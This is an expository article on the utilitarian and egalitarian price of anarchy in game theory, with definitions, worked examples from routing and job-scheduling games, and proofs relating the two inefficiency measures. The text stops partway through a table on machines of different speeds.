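# Utilitarian and egalitarian price of anarchy: how the measure of social cost changes inefficiency bounds in games

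## What do the two prices of anarchy measure?

The price of anarchy in game theory measures how much a group can lose when its members each act in their own interest without coordination. It is the cost of the worst stable situation divided by the cost of the best situation that a planner with full control could impose. A situation is stable if no member could do better by changing only their own behaviour. A price of 1 means that the planner could not improve on any stable situation, and a price of 2 means that the worst stable situation costs twice as much as the planner's best. Computer scientists introduced the measure in 1999 to study internet traffic, and researchers have since applied it to roads, shared computers, bandwidth and electricity markets.

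The price of anarchy is a ratio of social costs, but each outcome of a game gives every player a separate cost, so these must first be reduced to one number. The utilitarian price of anarchy uses the sum of the players' costs, while the egalitarian price of anarchy uses only the cost of the worst-off player. The same game, with the same behaviour, can have a small price on one measure and a very large price on the other.

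### Games, equilibria and optima

A game has $n$ players. Each player $i$ chooses an action from a finite list, and the players' actions together form an outcome $s$. In outcome $s$, player $i$ bears a nonnegative cost $c_i(s)$, such as minutes of delay or money. Each player's only aim is to keep their own cost low.

A pure equilibrium is a choice of action by every player such that none gains by changing only its own action. In symbols, $s$ is a pure equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every other action $s_i'$ open to that player,

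$$c_i(s) \le c_i(s_i', s_{-i}),$$

where $s_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everybody except $i$. The condition covers only solo moves. Two players who would both gain by switching together can still be stuck in a pure equilibrium, which is how an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it.

Some games have no pure equilibrium. If two players each show a coin, and one wants the coins to match while the other wants them to differ, one of them always has a reason to turn their coin over. In a mixed equilibrium, the players choose their actions at random, independently of one another, and no player can lower its expected cost by changing its own probabilities. A pure equilibrium is a mixed one in which every player puts all its probability on a single action. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one mixed equilibrium, and most of the literature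 uses "Nash equilibrium" for both kinds.

*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) also covers coarse correlated equilibria, a wider notion than pure and mixed equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution over outcomes that no player would leave by committing in advance to one fixed action. The players' choices may depend on one another, as when they all respond to the same signal. Every mixed equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. Widening the notion can only add candidates for the worst equilibrium, so the price of anarchy never falls when one moves from pure to mixed to coarse correlated equilibria.

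What remains is the yardstick. A social cost is the single number by which an observer judges an outcome, computed from the costs of all players. The total cost and the maximum cost are

$$C_{\text{sum}}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(s), \qquad C_{\max}(s) = \max_{i} c_i(s).$$

A social optimum is an outcome with the lowest possible social cost; it need not be an equilibrium. Write $S$ for the set of all outcomes and $E$ for the set of equilibria. The two prices of anarchy are then

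$$\text{utilitarian price} = \frac{\max_{s \in E} C_{\text{sum}}(s)}{\min_{s \in S} C_{\text{sum}}(s)}, \qquad \text{egalitarian price} = \frac{\max_{s \in E} C_{\max}(s)}{\min_{s \in S} C_{\max}(s)}.$$

For a mixed equilibrium, the numerator is the expected social cost. With the maximum cost, this is the expected value of the largest cost, which can be much higher than the largest of the players' expected costs. If the lowest possible cost is zero, Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, count the ratio as 1 when the equilibrium also costs zero and as infinite when it does not. The price of anarchy of a class of games, such as all road networks with a certain kind of link, is the highest value that games in the class reach or approach.

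### Two small games

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a bad equilibrium. Two suspects each choose to stay silent (cooperate) or confess (defect), and their costs are years in prison.

| Outcome | Costs | Total cost | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Only the first defects | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second defects | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Both defect | (2, 2) | 4 | 2 |

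Defecting gives each suspect a lower cost whatever the other does: 0 instead of 1 if the other cooperates, and 2 instead of 3 if the other defects. So the only equilibrium, pure or mixed, is for both to defect. Its total cost is 4 and the lowest possible total is 2, so the utilitarian price of anarchy is 4/2 = 2. Its maximum cost is 2 and the lowest possible maximum is 1, so the egalitarian price of anarchy is 2/1 = 2.

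These prices have no upper bound in general. If we replace the 2s in the last row with some larger number $M$, and the 3s with $M + 1$, defecting is still the better choice for each suspect, and both prices are now $M$. Roughgarden and Tardos observe of their own version of the dilemma that equilibria can be arbitrarily inefficient even in very simple games, so theorems about the price of anarchy always concern some restricted class of games.

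The prisoner's dilemma is also an unusually easy case, because both suspects would prefer the top row to the bottom row, so the inefficiency is clear without a social cost. The two measures agree because the same outcome is best under both and the game has only one equilibrium to put in the numerator.

In a second game, different outcomes minimize the total cost and the maximum cost. Each of two players picks A or B. If both pick A, each has cost 3. If both pick B, player 1 has cost 0 and player 2 has cost 5. If they pick differently, each has cost 6. Both matching outcomes are pure equilibria, because a player who switches alone raises their own cost to 6. The total cost is 6 for A and 5 for B, while the maximum cost is 3 for A and 5 for B. On total cost, B is the optimum and A the worst pure equilibrium, so the utilitarian price is 6/5 = 1.2. On maximum cost, A is the optimum and B the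 worst pure equilibrium, so the egalitarian price is 5/3, about 1.67.

The two prices therefore measure different gaps. Each has its own optimum in the denominator and may have its own worst equilibrium in the numerator. *Opinion Dynamics for Utility Maximizing Agents* (2024), a paper on games in which people form opinions, is one of the works that define both prices, and it separates them in this way. In the A/B game, neither matching outcome is better for both players, so there is no uncontroversial loss to measure. Each price is above 1 only because of a judgement about how to weigh one player's 5 against two players' 3s.

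Allowing mixed equilibria can change which price is larger. The A/B game has a mixed equilibrium in which player 1 picks A with probability 1/4 and player 2 picks A with probability 2/3. Their expected costs are 4 and 5.25, so the expected total is 9.25. The expected maximum is 5.25 because player 2's cost is at least as high as player 1's in every outcome. Including this equilibrium raises the utilitarian price to 1.85 and the egalitarian price to 1.75, whereas the egalitarian price was the larger one over pure equilibria.

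### Where the term comes from

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou called their measure the "coordination ratio" in the 1999 conference version of *Worst-case Equilibria* (journal version 2009). Papadimitriou introduced the name "price of anarchy" in 2001, and it replaced the earlier term.

Earlier work had compared the best equilibrium with the optimum, aiming to steer players towards that equilibrium. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou wanted to measure the loss from having no coordination at all, for which the worst equilibrium is the natural choice. The ratio for the best equilibrium is now called the price of stability. In the A/B game it equals 1 on both measures, because each optimum is also an equilibrium.

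The ratio came from computer science, where researchers had long rated fast but imperfect algorithms by how many times worse than optimal their answers could be. *The Price of Anarchy* (Robinson, 2004), a news article for mathematicians, explains that a ratio is practical because it stays the same when the problem grows in scale, whatever quantity is being measured. Economists knew that equilibria can be inefficient, but they had not systematically bounded the ratio. Papadimitriou's explanation to Robinson was that nobody can impose the social optimum in a market, whereas computer scientists are used to centrally controlled systems, where the optimum is the normal state of affairs.

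Both social costs appear in early work on the price of anarchy. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou pose their opening question in terms of total delay. They then study a much simpler network, a set of parallel links on which each player places some traffic, and use the expected maximum traffic over the links as the social cost. This measure fits the model because choosing among parallel links is the same problem as assigning jobs to machines, where the usual objective is to finish the last job as early as possible. Their best-known exact result, a price of 3/2 for two identical links, is an egalitarian price.

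The total returned as the objective after a lunch talk in the autumn of 1999. Robinson reports that Leonard Schulman told a group of Berkeley computer scientists about Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everybody's journey longer. In Braess's example the journey takes 1.5 units of time before the road opens and 2 afterwards, although 1.5 is still achievable. Papadimitriou pointed out that the ratio was 4/3 and asked whether one could bound it for all such networks. Éva Tardos, then visiting Berkeley, solved the problem within months with her student Tim Roughgarden. In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) add up the travel times of all drivers and prove that the largest possible ratio is 4/3 if latency, the delay on a link, is a linear function of the traffic on it. They also point out that the 1999 paper had a different objective, the load on the most congested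 link. Both prices are 4/3 in Braess's network, because all drivers take equally long at the equilibrium and at the optimum.

### Players, routes and links

The word "maximum" turns up in this literature in three places, and papers with similar titles can be about different ones.

Suppose Ana drives along a route of three links with a latency of 2 minutes each, and Ben drives along a single link with a latency of 5 minutes. If a driver's cost is the whole travel time, Ana's cost is 6 and Ben's is 5, so the total cost is 11 and the maximum cost is 6. Ana has the higher cost even though the slowest link is on Ben's route. Now suppose Ana and Ben are sending video instead of driving, and each one's cost is the latency of the slowest link on their route. With the same traffic on every link, Ana's cost drops to 2 and Ben's stays at 5, so the total cost is 7 and the maximum cost is 5.

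How a player combines the delays along its own route is part of the game, because it determines what the player wants and hence which outcomes are equilibria. The model in *Fast, Fair, and Efficient Flows in Networks* adds up the latencies along each route, then takes the maximum over the routes in use. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2011), in *Bottleneck Links, Variable Demand, and the Tragedy of the Commons*, study players who care about throughput, which depends on the most congested link of the route. They also study a family of path costs that lie between the sum of the link delays and the largest one.

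The highest congestion on any link in a network need not be any player's cost. *Bottleneck Routing Games with Low Price of Anarchy* (2010) uses it as the social cost. In the earlier studies of bottleneck games that the paper describes, each player's own cost is the highest congestion on its route. The highest congestion in the network then always equals the worst-off player's cost, so the resulting ratio is an egalitarian price of anarchy, but for a different game from the one Ana and Ben play as drivers. The two quantities are also equal when every route is a single link, which is why the 1999 paper could use them interchangeably.

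The utilitarian and egalitarian prices of anarchy differ only in how they combine the players' costs into a social cost. The game, including what each player minimises, is the same for both, and so are its equilibria.

### Why choose one or the other

Total cost is the natural choice when costs are of one kind and one player's saving can make up for another's loss, as with the hours a city's commuters lose or the fuel a fleet burns. Average cost gives the same price of anarchy as long as the number of players is fixed. Philosophers trace the idea of judging outcomes by their total to Jeremy Bentham, and the economist John Harsanyi later gave it a formal defence. The weakness of total cost is that it ignores how costs are distributed, so it treats costs of (0, 4) and (2, 2) as equal.

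Maximum cost suits cases where the last one to finish holds up everybody, as with a computation spread over many machines, and cases where fairness depends on how the worst-off person fares. The concern for fairness is usually associated with John Rawls. The drawback of this measure is that it ignores everyone else's costs. Costs of (5, 0, 0) and (5, 5, 5) have the same maximum, but few people would be indifferent between them.

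Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, give an example in which long-distance commuters have already driven a slow stretch of road when short-distance commuters join them, and both groups must then split between a fast link and a slow one. Who gets the fast link makes no difference to the total cost, but any extra weight on the worst-off commuter is a reason to give it to the long-distance commuters.

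They also argue that the choice should depend on what a planner can know. To rank outcomes by the maximum, the planner only needs to know which of two players is worse off. To rank them by the sum, the planner needs to know whether one player's gain outweighs another's loss. Both comparisons look easy for delays in minutes, but neither is easy for the value of irrigation water to farmers who grow different crops, another of their examples.

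## How far apart can the two prices be?

In a game with $n$ players, neither price of anarchy can be more than $n$ times the other. With 1,000 players, for example, one price can be 1 while the other is 1,000.

The bound follows from a simple fact about nonnegative numbers. The largest of them is at most their sum, and their sum is at most $n$ times the largest. For every outcome $s$,

$$C_{\max}(s) \le C_{\text{sum}}(s) \le n\,C_{\max}(s).$$

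The total cost equals the maximum cost when one player bears all of it, and is $n$ times the maximum when all $n$ players bear the same cost. The derivations and examples below are original unless a published work is named.

### Why the factor cannot exceed n

Write $P_{\text{sum}}$ for the utilitarian price and $P_{\max}$ for the egalitarian price. Let $u$ be an outcome with the lowest possible total cost and $m$ an outcome with the lowest possible maximum cost. Let $e$ be the equilibrium with the highest maximum cost. Then

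$$C_{\max}(e) \le C_{\text{sum}}(e) \le P_{\text{sum}}\,C_{\text{sum}}(u) \le P_{\text{sum}}\,C_{\text{sum}}(m) \le n\,P_{\text{sum}}\,C_{\max}(m).$$

The first step holds because no player's cost exceeds the total. The second holds because, by the definition of the utilitarian price, no equilibrium has a total above $P_{\text{sum}}$ times the lowest total. The third holds because $u$ minimizes the total, and the last because the total at $m$ is at most $n$ times the maximum at $m$. Dividing by $C_{\max}(m)$ gives $P_{\max} \le n\,P_{\text{sum}}$.

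For the opposite direction, let $f$ be the equilibrium with the highest total cost. Then

$$C_{\text{sum}}(f) \le n\,C_{\max}(f) \le n\,P_{\max}\,C_{\max}(m) \le n\,P_{\max}\,C_{\max}(u) \le n\,P_{\max}\,C_{\text{sum}}(u),$$

and dividing by $C_{\text{sum}}(u)$ gives $P_{\text{sum}} \le n\,P_{\max}$.

The inequalities between maximum and total cost hold in every outcome, so they also hold for expected values, and the proof therefore covers mixed and coarse correlated equilibria. If the lowest possible cost is zero under one measure, it is zero under the other, and the two prices are either both 1 or both infinite.

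The proof requires nonnegative costs. With costs of −3 and 1, the total is −2, which is less than the maximum of 1. *Lecture 7* (Mądry, Charab and Elguindy, 2012) turns payoffs into positive costs by reversing their sign and adding a large constant. This doesn't change the equilibria, but the size of the constant affects both ratios. The gap between the two prices has no limit when they are computed directly from the payoffs.

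Hanaka, Hirose and Ono (2021), in *Capacitated Network Design Games on a Generalized Fair Allocation Model*, use the same inequalities in a more concrete setting. Their players each build a route between the same two points. Every link has a price, which its users share, and a limit on the number of users. In networks made by joining links end to end or side by side, no player at an equilibrium pays more than the lowest possible total. Summing over all $n$ players shows that the utilitarian price is at most $n$. The egalitarian price is also at most $n$, because the lowest total is at most $n$ times the lowest maximum. This is tighter than the $n^2$ that the general bound would give for the egalitarian price, because it uses the limit on what each player pays.

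The factor-$n$ bound also holds for the price of stability, by the same proof with the best equilibria in place of the worst. Hanaka and colleagues report that when users split each link's price equally, the worst-case price of stability in the games they study is of the order of $\log n$ for the total cost but $n$ for the maximum cost.

### Two games at the limits

In Game A, every player starts with a cost of 1. Player 1 has no choice, and each other player can either keep their cost or pass it to player 1. With three players, there are four outcomes.

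| Player 2 | Player 3 | Costs | Total cost | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps | Keeps | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Passes | Keeps | (2, 0, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| Keeps | Passes | (2, 1, 0) | 3 | 2 |
| Passes | Passes | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |

Passing always lowers a player's own cost by 1, so the only equilibrium is the last row. The total cost is 3 in every row, so the utilitarian price is 1. The maximum cost is 3 at the equilibrium and 1 when everybody keeps their own cost, so the egalitarian price is 3. With $n$ players, the total is always $n$, and the maximum is $n$ at the equilibrium and still 1 when everybody keeps their own cost. The utilitarian price is therefore still 1, and the egalitarian price is $n$.

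Game A is artificial, but something similar can happen on a network. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, in *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games*, describe a route with $k$ stages in a row. Each stage has $k-1$ local players who cross only that stage, and one long-distance player crosses every stage. A stage has one short path of a single link and $k-1$ long paths of $k$ links each. The delay on a link is the number of players on it.

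Take $k = 10$, which gives 91 players. If everybody uses the short paths, each link carries 10 players. A local player has a delay of 10, the same as on a long path, so this is an equilibrium. The long-distance player has a delay of 100. If the local players moved to separate long paths, their delay would still be 10 and the long-distance player's would fall to 10, so the egalitarian price over pure equilibria is 10. The total delay is 1,000 at the equilibrium. The lowest possible total is 750, when half the players in each stage take the short path, so the utilitarian price is only 4/3.

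Game B has the opposite pattern. Player 1 chooses between two actions, and the other players have no choice. The "burden" action costs player 1 exactly 1 and also costs every other player 1. The "spare" action costs player 1 slightly more, say 1.01, and costs the others nothing. With three players:

| Player 1's action | Costs | Total cost | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
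| Spare | (1.01, 0, 0) | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Player 1 picks "burden" to save 0.01. That outcome also has the lowest maximum cost, so the egalitarian price is 1. The utilitarian price is 3/1.01, about 2.97. With $n$ players it is $n/1.01$, and replacing 1.01 with a number closer to 1 brings it as close to $n$ as we like. If both actions cost player 1 exactly 1, both are equilibria and the utilitarian price is exactly $n$. In that case the worst equilibrium has player 1 harming everybody else for no gain, but the definition of the price of anarchy still counts it.

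### When players bear equal costs

In Game A, the equilibrium divides costs very unequally, while the outcome that minimizes the highest cost to any player divides them equally. In Game B, the equilibrium divides costs equally, while the outcome with the lowest total cost puts all of it on one player. Two lemmas describe what happens when one of these outcomes divides costs equally.

**Equal costs at equilibrium.** If all players bear equal costs at every equilibrium, the egalitarian price is at most the utilitarian price.

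To prove it, take the equilibrium $e$ with the highest maximum cost. Each player's cost there is the average, so

$$C_{\max}(e) = \frac{C_{\text{sum}}(e)}{n} \le P_{\text{sum}}\,\frac{C_{\text{sum}}(u)}{n} \le P_{\text{sum}}\,\frac{C_{\text{sum}}(m)}{n} \le P_{\text{sum}}\,C_{\max}(m).$$

The last step holds because an average is never above the maximum. Dividing by $C_{\max}(m)$ gives $P_{\max} \le P_{\text{sum}}$.

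This argument follows a proof for road traffic in *Fast, Fair, and Efficient Flows in Networks*, which credits Weitz (2001) with the observation for traffic with a single origin and destination and also gives a version for several groups of drivers. In that version, the bound on a group's delay is multiplied by the total traffic divided by the group's own traffic, which is $n$ for $n$ groups of equal size.

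For a mixed equilibrium, the costs have to be equal in every outcome that can occur, and not only in expectation.

If all players bear equal costs at an outcome with the lowest total cost, the egalitarian price of anarchy is at least the utilitarian price.

Here the lowest maximum is at most $C_{\max}(u) = C_{\text{sum}}(u)/n$. The highest maximum at any equilibrium is at least $C_{\max}(f)$, where $f$ is the equilibrium with the highest total, and $C_{\max}(f)$ is at least the average cost $C_{\text{sum}}(f)/n$. Therefore

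$$P_{\max} \ge \frac{C_{\text{sum}}(f)/n}{C_{\text{sum}}(u)/n} = P_{\text{sum}}.$$

This holds for mixed equilibria without any extra condition.

If a game meets both conditions, the two prices are equal. The prisoner's dilemma meets them. Each suspect serves 2 years at the equilibrium and 1 year at the optimum, so both prices were 2. Changing one suspect's sentence is enough to make the prices differ. The variants below keep the same sentences for when only one suspect confesses, and both confessing is still the only equilibrium.

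| Variant | Both stay silent | Both confess | Utilitarian price | Egalitarian price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Second suspect goes free if both stay silent | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| Unequal sentences if both confess | (1, 1) | (2.5, 1.5) | 2 | 2.5 |

The middle row reaches the full factor of 2 for two players, and unlike Game B it does so without a tie.

The two prices of anarchy can be equal and still large. In a cost-sharing example from Roughgarden and Tardos, $k$ players choose between a link that costs $k$ and a link that costs just above 1, and the players on a link split its cost equally. It is an equilibrium for all players to choose the expensive link, because each pays 1 and would pay slightly more alone on the cheap link. In the optimum, all players choose the cheap link. Within each outcome every player pays the same amount, so both prices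 of anarchy are the same, close to $k$.

*Nonatomic Non-Cooperative Neighbourhood Balancing Games* (2023) gives an example with a very large population and two places to live. If everyone lives in the same place, each person bears a cost of 1. An even split is also an equilibrium, but each person then bears a cost of $(1+\alpha)/2$. Both prices are therefore $(1+\alpha)/2$, and $\alpha$ can be arbitrarily large.

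The prices can also agree when costs are unequal. In the opinion games of *Opinion Dynamics for Utility Maximizing Agents*, both prices are 1 whenever the equilibrium is a consensus, even if some players bear more cost than others, because each player then has its lowest possible cost. When the equilibrium is not a consensus, the paper takes the ratio of each player's equilibrium cost to its lowest possible cost. It bounds the egalitarian price by the largest of these ratios and the utilitarian price by their sum, so the two bounds can differ by a factor of $n$.

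That difference comes from the proof, not the game. If no player bears more than $\rho$ times its own lowest cost, the total cost is at most $\rho$ times the sum of those lowest costs, and no outcome can have a total below that sum. Therefore $\rho$ bounds both prices.

### Measuring the effect of inequality

We can make the role of inequality exact. Let $r(s)$ be the maximum cost in outcome $s$ divided by the average cost:

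$$r(s) = \frac{n\,C_{\max}(s)}{C_{\text{sum}}(s)}.$$

It is 1 when all players bear the same cost and $n$ when one player bears everything. With $e$, $f$, $u$ and $m$ as before, and all costs at the optimum above zero,

$$\frac{r(f)}{r(u)} \le \frac{P_{\max}}{P_{\text{sum}}} \le \frac{r(e)}{r(m)}.$$

For the upper bound, write each maximum as $r$ times the average. This gives

$$P_{\max} = \frac{C_{\max}(e)}{C_{\max}(m)} = \frac{r(e)}{r(m)} \cdot \frac{C_{\text{sum}}(e)}{C_{\text{sum}}(m)},$$

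and the last fraction is at most $P_{\text{sum}}$. The lower bound works the same way, starting from $P_{\max} \ge C_{\max}(f)/C_{\max}(u)$.

The factor-$n$ bounds and both lemmas are special cases of this formula. If a game has only one equilibrium, and the same outcome is best for the total and for the maximum, the formula's lower and upper bounds are equal, and the ratio of the prices is exactly the inequality $r$ at the equilibrium divided by $r$ at the optimum. In the last variant of the prisoner's dilemma, $r$ is 2.5/2 = 1.25 at the equilibrium and 1 at the optimum, so the egalitarian price is 1.25 times the utilitarian price.

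An unequal equilibrium does not make the two prices differ if the optimum is just as unequal. For example, if the only equilibrium has costs (4, 0) and costs (2, 0) are optimal on both measures, both prices are 2.

In *Average Unfairness in Routing Games*, Su, Alanqary and colleagues (2026) compare their measure, the average delay divided by the shortest delay of any user, with an older one, the longest delay divided by the shortest. Dividing the older measure by theirs gives $r$. They prove that their measure is never larger than the older one, and that the two are equal only if the traffic flow is completely fair, which corresponds to $r = 1$.

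All of this assumes that it makes sense to say two players bear the same cost. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), a paper on traffic control, points out that the literature often makes this assumption without stating it.

### Single games and classes of games

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias remark that in congestion games, where players share links or other resources, the utilitarian price is no greater than the egalitarian price. Their remark is about the worst case over a whole class of games, and the inequality can fail for a single congestion game. Game B shows that it also fails for games in general. They treat the remark as obvious, but there is a short argument for it.

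Any game with $n$ players can be turned into a larger game in which the players play $n$ separate copies at the same time. The roles rotate so that each player has every role exactly once, and each player's cost is the sum of its costs over the copies. If every copy is at $f$, the equilibrium with the highest total cost, no player can gain by changing its action in any copy, so the larger game is also at an equilibrium. Each player's cost is then $C_{\text{sum}}(f)$, because the player bears the cost of each role once. If every copy is at $u$, the outcome with the lowest total cost, each player's cost is $C_{\text{sum}}(u)$. The egalitarian price of the larger game is therefore at least the utilitarian price of the original.

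If a class of games contains the rotated version of each of its games, the egalitarian price of the class is therefore at least as high as its utilitarian price. Congestion games with linear delays are such a class, because the rotated version uses separate copies of the links and is still a congestion game with linear delays.

Rotation also removes the gap in Games A and B. In the three-player Game A, each player takes one turn as the player who receives the others' costs. Each player bears 3 at the equilibrium, and no outcome has a lower average cost, so the egalitarian price falls from 3 to 1. In Game B, each player takes one turn burdening the others. Each player bears 3 at the equilibrium and 1.01 at the optimum, so the egalitarian price rises from 1 to 2.97. The utilitarian prices do not change.

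## What happens when jobs choose machines?

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou computed the first prices of anarchy for a game in which jobs choose machines. Each of the $n$ jobs is a player, and its only choice is which of $m$ machines to run on. Job $i$ has a size $w_i$, the time it needs on a machine of its own. The load of a machine is the total size of its jobs, and a job's cost is the load of the machine it picks. The cost is the whole load because the machine works on its jobs in turn, in small slices, so they all finish at about the same time.

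The maximum cost is the makespan, which is the load of the fullest machine. If machine $j$ has load $L_j$ and runs $n_j$ jobs, the total cost is $\sum_j n_j L_j$. Unlike the makespan, the total cost depends on how many jobs share each machine.

This game always has a pure equilibrium, and the bounds that follow are all for pure equilibria. Dissatisfied jobs can reach one by moving one at a time. A job moves only if its new machine, with the job on it, has a lower load than its old machine had, so no move can raise the makespan. Gairing, Lücking and colleagues (2005), in *Structure and complexity of extreme Nash equilibria*, recall a proof that the moves eventually stop. If the jobs start from an assignment with the lowest possible makespan, they end at an equilibrium with that same makespan. The price of stability is therefore 1 for the makespan, and the remaining question is how bad the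 other equilibria can be.

### The bound for identical machines

On $m$ identical machines, the makespan at a pure equilibrium is at most $2 - 2/(m+1)$ times the lowest possible makespan, OPT.

Take an equilibrium with makespan $T$ and look at a machine with load $T$. If it runs a single job, that job has size $T$, and no assignment can have a lower makespan. Otherwise it runs at least two jobs, and the smallest of them has some size $w \le T/2$. That job has no reason to move, so every other machine $j$ satisfies $L_j + w \ge T$, and hence $L_j \ge T/2$. Adding up the loads gives

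$$\sum_i w_i \;\ge\; T + (m-1)\frac{T}{2} = \frac{(m+1)\,T}{2}.$$

The fullest machine always carries at least the average load, so $\text{OPT} \ge \frac{1}{m}\sum_i w_i$. Combining the two inequalities,

$$T \le \frac{2m}{m+1}\,\text{OPT} = \left(2 - \frac{2}{m+1}\right)\text{OPT}.$$

The bound is 4/3 for two machines and 3/2 for three, and it approaches 2 as the number of machines grows. It is tight for an instance with two jobs of size $m$ and $m(m-1)$ jobs of size 1. If the two large jobs share a machine and each other machine runs $m$ small jobs, the loads are $2m$ and $m$. This is an equilibrium because a large job that moved would still end up on a machine with load $2m$. But every machine can have a load of $m+1$ if the large jobs are on separate machines, each with one small job.

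Gairing and colleagues prove that approximating the makespan of the worst equilibrium to within a factor better than $2 - 2/(m+1)$ is NP-hard. *Selfish Jobs with Favorite Machines* (2017) reports that the price of anarchy stays the same if we count only equilibria that no group of jobs would leave together.

The bound depends on jobs being free to switch machines. *Price of Anarchy of Multi-Stage Machine Scheduling Games* (Chen and Huang, 2025) studies jobs that arrive one after another and each permanently take the machine with the least load. On $m$ machines, the worst ratio is exactly $2 - 1/m$, or 3/2 for two machines. For example, if jobs of sizes 1, 1 and 2 arrive in that order, the small ones take separate machines and the large one finishes at time 3, while the optimum is 2. This is not an equilibrium of the original game, because the small job that shares a machine with the large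 one would rather switch. For jobs that pass through several stages, each with its own machines, the paper shows that the worst ratio lies between $2 - 1/m$ and $3 - 1/m$, where $m$ is now the number of machines in the largest stage.

### Four jobs, three prices

With two machines, the tight example has four jobs, of sizes 2, 2, 1 and 1. It has two equilibria, not counting those that only swap the machines.

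| Assignment | Loads | Makespan | Total cost | Sum of squared loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {2, 2} and {1, 1} | 4 and 2 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| {2, 1} and {2, 1} | 3 and 3 | 3 | 12 | 18 |

No assignment has a makespan below 3, a total cost below 12 or a sum of squares below 18. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3 for the makespan, 1 for the total cost and 10/9 for the sum of squares. Going from the top row to the bottom row lowers each large job's cost by 1 and raises each small job's cost by 1, so the total cost stays at 12.

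With three machines, which equilibrium is worse can depend on the measure of social cost. The jobs are now two of size 3 and six of size 1. If the large jobs share a machine, the loads are 6, 3 and 3, and the total cost is $2 \cdot 6 + 3 \cdot 3 + 3 \cdot 3 = 30$. If all loads are 4, the total cost is $8 \cdot 4 = 32$. These are the only equilibria, and 30 is the lowest possible total cost. The egalitarian price is 6/4 = 1.5, and the worst equilibrium is the one in which the large jobs share a machine. The utilitarian price is 32/30, about 1.07, and the worst equilibrium is the balanced one.

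### From the total towards the maximum

The sum of squared loads equals the total cost with each job weighted by its size. Each job on a machine with load $L$ has cost $L$, and the sizes of the jobs on that machine add up to $L$, so $\sum_j L_j^2 = \sum_i w_i c_i$. When every job has size 1, this is the ordinary total cost.

Gairing, Lücking and colleagues, in *The Price of Anarchy for Polynomial Social Cost*, replace the square with any whole power $d \ge 2$ and judge an assignment by $\sum_j L_j^d$. Raising the power gives the fuller machines more influence. In the limit only the fullest one matters, because

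$$L_{\max} \;\le\; \Big(\sum_j L_j^d\Big)^{1/d} \;\le\; m^{1/d}\,L_{\max},$$

and $m^{1/d}$ tends to 1 as $d$ grows. At the other end, $d = 1$ gives the sum of the loads, which is the same for every assignment, so the price is 1.

For pure equilibria on identical machines, they prove that the worst-case price is exactly

$$\frac{(2^d-1)^d}{(d-1)(2^d-2)^{d-1}}\left(\frac{d-1}{d}\right)^d.$$

The proof begins by setting aside every job larger than the average load. Such a job has a machine to itself both at equilibrium and at the optimum, so it cannot raise the price. Among the remaining machines, no load is more than twice the smallest load $\lambda$, for the same reason as in the makespan proof. Moving load from a machine in the middle of this range to a fuller one raises the sum of powers, so the worst case has almost all loads at $\lambda$ or $2\lambda$. If a share $y$ of the machines has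 load $2\lambda$, the average load is $(1+y)\lambda$. The optimum can do no better than give every machine the average, so the price is at most

$$\frac{1 + (2^d-1)\,y}{(1+y)^d}.$$

The worst share is $y = \frac{2^d-1-d}{(2^d-1)(d-1)}$, and substituting it into this expression gives the exact formula. For $d = 2$, the share is 1/3 and the price is 9/8. The three-machine example attains this price, with a sum of squares of 54 at equilibrium and 48 at the optimum.

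The raw price grows quickly with $d$, partly because powers magnify every ratio. Taking the $d$-th root removes this magnification, so the result can be compared with the price for the makespan.

| Power $d$ | Four-job example, $d$-th root of price | Worst case, $d$-th root of price | Share of overloaded machines in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 33% |
| 3 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 29% |
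| 4 | 1.14 | 1.18 | 24% |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.45 | 11% |
| 100 | 1.32 | 1.89 | 1% |
| Makespan | 1.33 | 2 | tends to 0 |

As the power rises, the worst case changes from one machine in three being overloaded to only one among very many, which is also the worst case for the makespan.

### Machines of different speeds

Let a job of size $w$ take time $w/s$ on a machine of speed $s$, so that a machine's load is the total size of its jobs divided by its speed. Suppose one machine has speed $s > 1$ and the other speed 1, and there are two jobs, of sizes $s$ and 1. If the large job is on the fast machine and the small job is on the slow one, both costs are 1. If the jobs are swapped, the large job has cost $s$ and the small one $1/s$. Moving to the fast machine would give the large job a cost of $(s+1)/s$, so it stays where it is as long as $s \le 1 + 1/s$, which holds up to the golden ratio, $s \approx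 1.618$. At that speed the egalitarian price is 1.618, while the utilitarian price is only $(1.618 + 0.618)/2 \approx 1.12$.

*The price of anarchy on uniformly related machines revisited* (Epstein and van Stee, 2009) gives the egalitarian price of anarchy on two machines for every speed ratio $s$. It is $1 + s/(s+2)$ up to $s = \sqrt{2}$, then $s$ up to the golden ratio, and $1 + 1/s$ beyond that. The worst case is therefore about 1.618 for two machines, and it is 2 for three machines.

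With more machines the price has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly, in proportion to $\log m / \log\log m$. Epstein and van Stee show that the growth comes from the variety of speeds. If the machines have at most $p$ different speeds, with $p \ge 2$, the worst-case price is exactly $p + 1$, however many machines there are. (If the speed can also depend on the job, the price is unbounded even for two machines.)

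*Strong Price of Anarchy for Machine Load Balancing* (Fiat, Kaplan and colleagues, 2007) describes the instance that Czumaj and Vöcking used to prove the slow growth. A small version has 65 machines and 64 jobs.

| Machines | Speed | Jobs on each | Size of each job | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 24 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 24 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |

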